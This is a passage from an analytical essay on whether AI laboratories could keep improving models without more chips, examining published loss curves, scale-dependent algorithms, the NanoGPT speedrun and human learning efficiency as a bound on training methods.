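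nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's capabilities began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's prediction loss was barely moving at the time. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that reinforcement learning had the same effect there, only later.

### Anthropic's curve and the size of its runs

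Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing the equivalent curve for Anthropic. The two companies used different text, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not the values of 0.24 at one company and 0.76 at the other.

The prediction loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, reached 0.237. The models released since Mythos Preview cover too few months to show clearly whether the pace changed.

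The case for acceleration rests mainly on three unreleased Anthropic models, which had losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. From Mythos Preview to the November model, loss fell by about 0.043 a year, twice the earlier pace. But this rate mixes two kinds of date. Internal models are dated well before they would reach customers, so adding them to the end of a line of released models makes the line steeper. Comparing the internal models only with each other gives about 0.05 a year, based on three points in one quarter. METR seems right that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

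Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. These include some of the models that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that many used far less and that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

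10^26 FLOP is not much compute for a frontier laboratory. The hypothetical laboratory with one million chips could finish a run of that size in three days using all its chips, or in a month using a tenth of them. Kaplan thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, because most recent gains in capability have come from algorithmic progress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP as their threshold for a frontier model.

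The disclosure also affects outside estimates of efficiency. If analysts assumed too much compute for recent Claude models, those models were more efficient than they looked. The estimated rate of improvement would not change if analysts overestimated compute by the same factor every year, but the real rate would be higher than estimated if that factor grew over time.

### Converting a fall in loss into effective compute

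The scaling law, with its floor E and exponent a, also converts a fall in loss into effective compute:

loss = E + k·(g·C)^(−a)

Let f be the share of the reducible loss that remains after an improvement. Effective compute g·C must then have grown by a factor of

m = (1/f)^(1/a).

If an improvement removes 10% of the reducible loss, f is 0.9, and m depends on the assumed exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, m is (1/0.9)^20, or about 8. With an exponent of 0.1, it is (1/0.9)^10, or about 3.

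The floor matters just as much, because it determines what share of the reducible loss a given drop removes. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.876 to 0.761, a drop of 0.115. That is 13% of the reducible loss if there is no floor and 31% if the floor is 0.5. The table gives the growth in effective compute for this drop under various assumptions, all made up for illustration.

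| Floor (E) | Exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.1 | Exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17× | 4× | 2.6× |
| 0.3 | 86× | 9× | 4.4× |
| 0.5 | 1,500× | 39× | 11× |

Some of these combinations are less plausible than others, because when researchers fit the law to real training runs, a higher floor usually comes with a larger exponent. The true answer is therefore less likely to lie in the bottom left corner. Even so, researchers cannot tell a gain of 4× from one of 40× using the published losses alone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki acknowledged the unknown floor as a weakness of the measure.

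OpenAI is in a much better position because it can train one recipe at several sizes and measure how far the loss falls for each tenfold increase in compute. If that figure were 0.07 near present levels (again an invented number), a drop of 0.115 would be equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of about 10^(0.115/0.07), or 44. If it were 0.15, the same drop would be equivalent to a factor of about 6. For modest changes in loss, this one number can replace both constants, and publishing it would settle most of the question.

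The multiple would still need to be divided between the efficiency gain g and physical compute C. Raschka asks for a version of OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would make this possible. A 39× rise in effective compute would mean that methods and data improved by 39× if the run was the same size, but by only 3.9× if it was ten times larger.

Anthropic disclosed that its prediction loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. If loss scales with effective compute with an exponent of 0.1 and has no floor, effective compute grew about fivefold in under two and a half years. Any floor above zero makes that growth larger. If Fable 5.2 was among the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, physical compute can account for much of the growth only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training run used several times less than 10^26 FLOP.

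### Why OpenAI's curve bent

One thing can be worked out without knowing either constant. According to the scaling law, the yearly fall in loss is approximately

a × (loss − E) × (yearly growth of ln(g·C)).

The first two factors are nearly the same just before and just after February 2026, so a fall in loss 7.1 times as fast means that the logarithm of effective compute grew about 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI's effective compute in pretraining had been growing by 1.5× a year, the new rate would be 1.5^7.1, or about 18× a year. If it had been growing by 3× a year, the new rate would be about 2,400× a year.

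The second figure is very hard to believe. Either OpenAI's released base models gained surprisingly little effective compute each year before 2026, or part of the break comes from the measurement. Either way, the break is weaker evidence of how fast efficiency can rise.

In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problems around March 2026, and then trained several progressively larger models on chips it had accumulated in the meantime. gw estimates that five or six months separated the first of these models from GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs last three to four months, so there was time for such a sequence. gw does not claim to be certain but considers this the leading explanation.

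With a fixed stock of chips, this is the one-off reallocation already described, so it would not count as headroom. Only a laboratory that had been training on a small part of its stock could make it.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the culmination of a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Putting two years of work into a single model produces a sudden drop in loss, even if the researchers made discoveries at a steady pace. These efficiency gains are real and count as headroom that software has captured, but the four-year average of 0.057 a year is a fairer basis for extrapolation than the 2026 speed.

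The backlog probably does not explain the whole break. Mowshowitz reads the chart as putting GPT-5.5 about level with GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025. If GPT-5.5 was the smaller of the two, the accumulated research had made training more efficient without lowering the best loss OpenAI had already reached. Most of the fall to 0.761 came afterwards, within months. That is a reasonable time for larger runs but a short one for a new body of research, so the successive scale-ups gw describes probably explain a substantial part of the fall.

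**New algorithms and data** are the explanation that matters most for fixed chips. *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article, says OpenAI has reported that its coding system, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining. The article also cites METR's estimate that capability at Anthropic is growing at 1.9 times its historical pace. If AI systems have begun to find improvements faster than people did, the 2026 rate might continue or rise. The loss data are compatible with this explanation but give little reason to prefer it to the alternatives, since a curve of loss against date looks the same whether the improvement came from g or C.

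A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can change a model's loss even if the model predicts the text equally well, because loss is an average per token. OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o. With a larger vocabulary, the same code usually becomes fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the whole text exactly as well as before would have a loss about 5% higher, or roughly 0.95 instead of 0.90. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this.

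An error of that kind would hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the first part of the curve too flat and the ratio of seven too high. But the switch happened in 2024, so it cannot have caused the fall in 2026.

OpenAI admits that its held-out test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI tested every model on the same text, so much of the luck in choosing it affects them all equally. But the curve could still be distorted if the data used for newer models has become more similar to the sample. Anthropic's curve is some reassurance, since it comes from different text and also seems to steepen in 2026, though by much less. Any apparent gain that came from the tokenizer or a lucky sample would not help a laboratory get more from its chips.

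Anthropic's loss curve is better evidence than OpenAI's that a laboratory could get more capability from the chips it already has. OpenAI's loss fell much further in 2026, but nobody outside the company knows how much of that came from larger training runs. Anthropic's loss fell slowly, but most of its released models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so more of the improvement probably came from better methods and data. Although the individual runs were small, Anthropic's total compute was growing quickly while its researchers found these improvements, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

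## Gains with and without larger training runs

The argument's second premise is that efficiency would keep rising without larger training runs. Past gains are weaker evidence for this if much of the improvement came from scale-dependent algorithms, whose benefit grows with the size of the run.

### Parallel and diverging curves

On a graph of reducible loss (the part above the floor E) against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, the scaling law is a straight line that slopes down. A better method has a lower line, and the horizontal distance between the two lines is the efficiency gain.

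If the lines are parallel, the method is scale-independent, meaning that its gain is the same at every scale. A method that halves the compute needed in a run of 10^15 FLOP also halves it at 10^25 FLOP, so a laboratory can measure the gain once, in a small run.

If the new line is steeper, the algorithm is scale-dependent, and the gap between the lines widens as training runs get larger. The lines are far apart on the right, but on the left, where runs are small, they may touch or cross, which makes the new method useless or harmful there.

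If an improvement yields larger gains in larger training runs, its benefit grows as new chips let a laboratory do larger runs. When deliveries stop, the laboratory keeps the gain at the largest scale it can reach, which may be very large, but that gain no longer grows.

The algebra is short. The old and new methods reach the same loss when

k_old · C_old^(−a_old) = k_new · C_new^(−a_new).

If the exponents are equal, C_old/C_new is constant. If a_new is larger, the ratio is proportional to C_new^(a_new/a_old − 1), so it grows with the size of the run.

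*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives one example of a gain that did not depend on larger models and one that did. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in use. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Researchers first tried it in 2019, mostly on small models that had enough memory already, and saw little benefit. It became important once models were large enough for memory to be a constraint.

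### Accounting for a gain of 22,000×

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find which inventions from 2012 to 2023 produced the 22,000× gain implied by *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They replaced parts of a small Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a set loss. The parts included the activation function, the normalisation, the optimiser and the way the network encodes word order. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

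The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was standard for language before the Transformer arrived in 2017. The measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues then took estimates from the literature for things they had not tested: 3× for better data, 1.6× for better tokenizers and 2× for mixture-of-experts networks, which activate only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

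Most of the missing gain appears to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, the Transformers improved faster as compute increased, with a scaling exponent of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTMs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3×10^16 FLOP. Under the formula above, these exponents imply that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. At 2017 compute levels, the advantage would be about 77×.

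Later refinements to the Transformer, by contrast, barely changed the slope. A Transformer with its post-2017 parts removed had an exponent of 0.089, so its line was almost parallel to the modern Transformer's. Changing the optimiser also left the slope about the same.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. Kaplan scaling, an influential recipe from 2020, put most of any extra compute into a larger model. Chinchilla scaling, which replaced it in 2022, increases model size and data in equal proportion. The two recipes give similar results in fairly small runs, but the results differ more as runs get larger. This calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan scaling before 2022, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they did.

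At 1.3×10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute of a notable model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to Kaplan-style Transformers gives a 352× gain, the change of recipe gives 3.7×, and everything else gives 2.6×. The combined gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the combined gain when measured logarithmically.

The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot. Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and increases only the compute, at the historical rate of about 4.1× a year. Its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays the same relative to an ordinary Transformer, assuming the mixture-of-experts gain is a constant 2×. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips already uses Transformers, so the 63% figure is not relevant to it.

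### A long extrapolation from small models

The models in these experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the fits start at 10^16 FLOP. By the 6ND rule, with 40 tokens per parameter, training the largest Transformer took about 2×10^17 FLOP. The fitted range therefore spans little more than one OOM, and the extrapolation to 1.3×10^22 FLOP extends nearly five OOMs beyond it. A run of 10^26 FLOP is almost four OOMs beyond that.

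Over that distance, small errors in the slope greatly change the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Revising the paper had a similar effect. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses the first version, gives the total as 21,400×, almost exactly the figure to be explained. The current version gives 3,360×, which is too small to match that figure by a factor of 6.5.

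The conclusion that most of the gain depended on scale is more robust, since it holds across the whole 25% range, but it could still be wrong in either direction. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. But the constant 2× for mixture-of-experts networks is probably too low. Forethought cites two papers, *Towards Greater Leverage* and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, that estimate gains of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but both papers find that the gain increases with compute.

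Holding the scale constant gives a slower rate. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a 2026 follow-up, puts the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 155× for runs of 10^18 FLOP, or 1.58× a year. Even this depends mostly on the Transformer. From 2019 to 2023, when the Transformer was already in use, the same experiments imply a gain of only 2.85×, which is 1.3× a year. A laboratory whose chips stopped growing could therefore go several years with little to show for its work on model design, and then gain a great deal from one new architecture. (These figures leave out data.)

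### Davidson's correction

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that growing runs inflate measured progress but expects the effect to be small, given how companies probably measure it. The argument uses invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3×10^25 FLOP. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it works out that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain is

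10^26 / (3×10^25) ≈ 3.3×.

But this comparison is made at the 2026 scale, which the company could not have reached on fixed hardware. To measure the gain at constant compute, it should train a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match that model. If they would need 2.5×10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×, and the rest of the gain in the original comparison came from growth in compute.

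The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements. In another of Davidson's hypothetical examples, mixture-of-experts networks are worth 1.1× at 10^20 FLOP and 4× at 10^25 FLOP. A company whose baseline was the methods it used at 10^20 FLOP would credit the whole 4× to mixture-of-experts. But if the gain grows smoothly in between, tripling the compute raises it by only about 13%. By the next measurement, mixture-of-experts is part of the baseline, so further growth in compute no longer adds to its recorded gain. Measuring every few months therefore removes most of the distortion.

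With the actual exponents for LSTMs and Transformers, tripling the compute raises the Transformer's advantage by about 1.5×. A company that measures once a year could therefore overstate the gain from an invention like the Transformer by half, though few inventions are like it.

Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, including in the rumoured gains of 10× a year. If those rumours come from the calculation above and need the same proportional correction, the gain would be 7.5× a year, which is still enough for the premise. The defence does not apply to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fitted one curve to eleven years of models whose training runs kept growing.

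Any large laboratory could replace the invented numbers with real ones by training a model with its current methods at last year's scale and publishing the result. This would be valuable because, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress could accelerate on fixed compute, more than all the paper's other parameters combined.

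### Finding new methods at a fixed scale

Davidson's correction concerns the value of known methods. Larger runs may also help researchers find new ones, because a scale-dependent algorithm can look unpromising until someone tries it on a large model.

Josephson, a co-author of *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, thinks this dependence on large-scale compute is a serious obstacle. On a model with 165 million parameters, three scale-independent improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5×, while the Transformer gives a gain of 10× to 50× at large scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to advances that need a lot of compute. Davidson had objected earlier that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or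 hundreds of H100s, which would have counted as large a few years ago.

That reply applies more to small laboratories than to large ones with fixed stocks of chips. After deliveries stopped, the hypothetical laboratory with a million chips could still run experiments on hundreds of chips each, and could run thousands of them at once if it gave up other work. But it could not discover methods that only begin to help in training runs larger than its chips can support.

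The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much a laboratory can achieve at a smaller scale than the leading laboratories. Export controls limited its access to the best chips, but it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale, but DeepSeek still made good use of them with far less hardware than the leading American laboratories have now.

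Forethought describes each level of compute as opening a new pool of algorithms that are not worth using below it. On this view, a halt stops new pools from opening, which is a reason to expect slower progress. But the modest gains at 10^18 FLOP are also weak evidence of how many good methods remain at 10^26 FLOP, where only a handful of companies have been able to search, and only briefly. Forethought concludes that scale dependence could raise or lower an estimate of progress on fixed chips. Measurements support the case for slower progress, but so far the idea that many good methods remain at the frontier is supported only by analogy, such as the fact that organising 10,000 people well brings larger gains than organising ten.

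Nobody has published a curve showing how efficiency gains in reinforcement learning vary with compute, but there are reasons to expect the gains to depend on scale. Reinforcement learning reinforces successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and small models level off well below large ones. If the gains do depend on scale, a laboratory that couldn't train larger base models would keep the benefit its present ones allow, but any further benefit would have to come from better base models of the same size or better ways of training them.

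The same uncertainty matters for regulation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposed treaty, would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3× a year. Forethought points out that if much of this fall came from training runs getting larger, the cap would stay effective for longer than the proposal assumes, and the research restrictions would be less necessary.

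### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun comes closest to a direct test. Contributors train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on a collection of web text called FineWeb, and try to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The hardware and the target never change, so a faster time has to come from software.

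The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and brought the time down to 86 seconds, a 31-fold improvement. On 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the first record.

Brunborg's method alone cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The computer's ordinary processors had been mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text. The table records which tokens follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that appear only one to five times in that text, including lines from *Moby-Dick*, the record-setting model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. But most of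 the benefit comes from standard phrases and other routine text.

This is an example of getting more from existing hardware, but it is weaker evidence about frontier training, because a large model trained on trillions of tokens has already learned the common phrases and many of the rarer passages. A table of continuations helps with recall but probably does much less for reasoning. The previous record, which cut the time from 67.6 seconds to 39.9, also relied partly on a large table of short sequences, so the steadier progress up to March 2026 is a better guide to frontier training.

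Much of that earlier progress came from outside the contest. Techniques that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries account for 6.7× of the 31×, and existing ideas that they adapted account for another 3.0×. Ideas that originated in the speedrun account for only 1.6×. Sorting records this way takes some judgement, since many combine several changes, but only one of the first 20 was based on a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. The contest started well behind the state of the art, and contributors spent the first months catching up.

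The speedrun is an imperfect model of a laboratory cut off from new chips, because the contestants kept the same hardware but borrowed ideas from a wider field that was growing quickly. The comparison fits a halt at one company, which could still read other people's papers, better than a halt that affected everyone.

AI systems can now rediscover or replace a good part of this work. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 AI models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in about nine days. Some of the human solutions may have been in its training data.

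The yearly rate depends on the start date. Counted from the first record, a 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5× a year. But the speedrun started from a copy of a 2019 model, and many of the techniques it borrowed were years old. Gundlach therefore treats it as a record of progress since 2019 and gets about 1.6× a year with data and model size held constant. This is very close to the 1.58× from the LSTM and Transformer experiments, though Gundlach finds the match suspicious. For 2019 to 2023, the years both methods cover, the speedrun implies a total gain of 6.8×, while the experiments give 2.85×.

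Nearly all of the speedrun's gain came from needing fewer FLOP. Higher utilisation and other improvements that leave the FLOP count unchanged contributed only about 1.1×, because the starting code already used the chips well. This suggests that a frontier laboratory that has tuned its software for years will also have to get most of its further gains from better methods.

Some evidence suggests that the gains carry over to larger models. Gundlach found similar improvements at 124 million parameters, in a parallel contest for a model of about 350 million, and at 1.5 billion, although the gains were slightly larger in the smallest models. Muon, an optimiser that began in the speedrun, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other tricks are settings tuned for one model size, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some are unlikely to scale.

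None of the speedrun's methods is clearly scale-dependent, as expected, because a method that only helps at 10^24 FLOP would never set a record in a run about a million times smaller. The contest therefore selects against scale-dependent inventions, which Gundlach and colleagues found to matter most, so the estimate of 1.6× a year is more likely to be too low for a frontier laboratory than too high.

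It also leaves out improvements in data. Gundlach estimates that better data, and better use of it, would raise the rate to about 2.2× a year, close to the 1.9× that Patel and Han found in small runs. At 2.2× a year, a laboratory would need almost nine years to gain 3 OOMs. To gain them in three years, the laboratory would need the 10× a year that Ho guessed for the frontier, and no experiment at constant scale has yet shown a sustained rate that high.

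## Human learning as a reference point for the ceiling

The argument's third premise is that the ceiling is far off. Nobody knows what the best possible training method looks like, so nobody can measure the distance to it. But if some existing learner is more efficient than present AI systems, the ceiling must be at least as high as that learner's efficiency. The obvious candidate is a person, who can become a good AI researcher after about thirty years of experience, with a brain that runs on roughly 20 watts.

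This proves that such learning is possible, but it doesn't show how to find the method or how well the method would run on AI chips, which store and move data very differently from a brain.

Ajeya Cotra used the same idea in 2020 to forecast when AI would transform the economy. According to Epoch AI, Cotra treated the brain as a "proof of concept" and reasoned that the compute that "trained" it should be enough to train a general intelligence. Cotra's report estimated that compute in six ways, called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the computation in one brain as it grows up, and the evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons.

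Cotra's central forecast, the 2050s, now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes this mainly to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year, while later data suggest 200%. The anchors have held up reasonably well, although Astral Codex Ten admits this may have been luck.

### A lifetime of learning in FLOP

The usual calculation is

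10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP,

where 10^9 seconds is a little under 32 years. The invented laboratory with one million chips could do that much computation in 42 minutes. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took nearly as much to train (7.8×10^23 FLOP), and nobody would put it in charge of a research team.

The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second is the less certain of the two inputs. Its standard source is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith gives most weight to the "mechanistic method", which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts closely enough to reproduce its abilities. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (the junctions between neurons), and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second,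 for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

The other methods are mostly checks on this range. One starts with a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina or part of the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Another uses the brain's energy use and Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to get an upper bound. A third uses the communication bandwidth between parts of the brain, but Carlsmith did not vet those estimates.

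Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. These are estimates of what would be enough, so the true minimum could be well below them. They also assume the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, which real AI chips often lack. Carlsmith warns that the choice of experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

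If the human brain performs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, it performs 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime of 10^9 seconds. This leaves four orders of magnitude of uncertainty before we make any assumptions about AI.

### Forethought's two estimates

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill published the first estimate in February 2025 in a rough research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* They assumed that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would be as large a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2, which would put its training run at 10^29 FLOP. If each of its computations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would be 5 OOMs less efficient at learning than a person. They added 4 to 12 OOMs for improvements beyond human learning, for a total of 9 to 17, and took the midpoint of 13.

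The second, more detailed estimate comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from an AI system that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that training the system takes 10^28 FLOP and that it matches a human expert per unit of compute used to run it.

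The assumptions are fairly consistent with each other. A run of 10^28 FLOP over about four months uses 10^21 FLOP per second. The same chips could afterwards run the equivalent of a million brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 1,000 × 30 × 30, or 900,000, of these brain equivalents.

Such a system would be 4 OOMs less efficient at learning than a person. Davidson and Houlden widen this to between 2 and 6 because both the training run and the brain's compute are uncertain. They then list seven ways in which a learner could improve on a person:

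| Factor | Reason for expecting a gain | Multiple | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | A life is too short to train so large a network fully | 10× to 100,000× | 1 to 5 |
| Relevance | An expert spends at most about 8 hours a day on focused, relevant study | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |
| Data quality | Most study material is far from the best possible | 3× to 300× | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Biological constraints | Signals are slow, and each synapse learns only from nearby activity | 3× to 100× | 0.5 to 2 |
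| Variation between people | Combining the best existing genetic variants would raise intelligence | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning rules | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome limits how complex its rules can be | 3× to 30× | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Coordination | AI systems could share internal states directly, without language | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | | 4 to 14 |

The lower ends of the ranges add up to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and the upper ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 extremely high and suspected that some gains were counted more than once, so they lowered the upper total to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. They convert this to 6 to 16 years of AI progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Their model attributes only half of that progress to software, so software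 improving at its old pace would take twice as long to produce these gains.

Some of the ranges have a traceable basis. For variation between people, a rough calculation suggests that doubling the brain's computation corresponds to about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would take a little over three doublings, or about 10× the computation. Other ranges are close to pure judgement. The range for better learning rules is 3× to 30×, but it is hard to see what rules out 1.5× or 300×.

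Davidson and Houlden write that the estimate of gains beyond the brain "involves a fair amount of guesswork" and call it a massive remaining uncertainty. They title their limitations section "Garbage in, garbage out" and say the warning applies most to their assumption about the distance to effective limits.

The treatment of double counting is also lopsided. If two headings partly describe the same gain, the overlap inflates the sum of the lower ends too, but the bottom of the range stays at 4. The lower end of every factor is at least 3×, so the table doesn't allow for the possibility that any of them gives no gain.

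Coordination seems out of place because it increases what a team can do with a given set of trained models but does not reduce the compute needed to train any of them.

### Whether to count evolution

One objection is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping how a newborn's brain is wired and how it learns, so perhaps the brain's training compute should include evolution's. Cotra's evolution anchor estimates evolution's compute at 10^41 FLOP by multiplying about 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^25 FLOP per second for all the nervous systems alive at a time. If that compute were included, people would be vastly less efficient learners than any AI system, and the gap that Forethought found would disappear.

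Leaving evolution out is right when locating a ceiling. The compute counted as training a language model does not include the years of experiments that led to the transformer, because a laboratory that knows the design can reuse it without repeating them. Evolution was a similar search, and the genome is its result. Davidson and Houlden put the genome's capacity at no more than about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so the genome cannot specify them one by one, and most of what an adult expert knows must come from experience.

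Still, 125 megabytes would be a very long description of a learning algorithm, far longer than the code that defines a transformer and its optimiser. Human learning may owe its efficiency to many specific innate tendencies rather than one simple rule. If so, a laboratory would have to discover substitutes for many of them.

This makes the method harder to find but doesn't lower the ceiling. The hypothetical laboratory would need 10^14 months to repeat 10^41 FLOP of search. Researchers search much more efficiently than natural selection, but the existence of an efficient learner is no evidence that finding one takes little compute. That difficulty bears on the later premises, about automated researchers and feedback.

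Culture raises a similar question, since a student learns from textbooks that took many other lifetimes to produce. Here the comparison is roughly fair, because language models learn from the same books, and figures for their training compute also leave out the work of writing them.

### Scaling laws for language models, applied to a brain

The largest factor in the table, more data, depends on Chinchilla scaling, under which a model should be trained on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. Davidson and Houlden count the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and assume it receives one data point a second, or about 10^9 in thirty years. By this count, the brain has 100,000 parameters for every data point. A much smaller network that learned for much longer should do equally well with less compute. Tamay Besiroglu wrote code to calculate the saving for them and found it to be 4.5 orders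 of magnitude.

The result is easy to reproduce with the constants that DeepMind published in 2022 for its Chinchilla work:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

For N = 10^14 parameters and D = 10^9 data points, the parameter term is less than 0.01 and the data term is 1.24. The network that reaches the same total loss with the least training compute has about 2.6×10^8 parameters and trains on about 8×10^9 data points. Training it takes 1.3×10^19 FLOP, nearly 5 orders of magnitude less than 10^24.

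But a network of that size is only about twice as large as the smallest GPT-2, and one H100 could train it in nine hours. If the formula applied to brains, a person with thirty years of experience would predict no better than this small model. The formula describes transformers, and a transformer that has seen only 10^9 tokens cannot get its data term below 1.24, however large it is. People clearly learn more from each piece of experience than a transformer does, so their learning must follow some other law, and nobody has measured its exponents.

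In Forethought's podcast episode with Davidson, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), researcher James Tillman also doubts the estimate based on Chinchilla scaling, in which the ideal brain is the size of a honeybee's and learns for a million years. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain's best ratio of data to parameters could be completely different from Chinchilla's. They fall back on the argument that animals don't live long enough to train a large brain fully, which is plausible but gives no number.

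Counting only one data point a second is another weakness of the estimate. The eyes and ears deliver far more than one token's worth of information in a second, though much of it is repetitive. With a hundred data points a second, the formula gives a minimum of about 5×10^22 FLOP for an equivalent network, which is only 20× (1.3 OOMs) less than 10^24.

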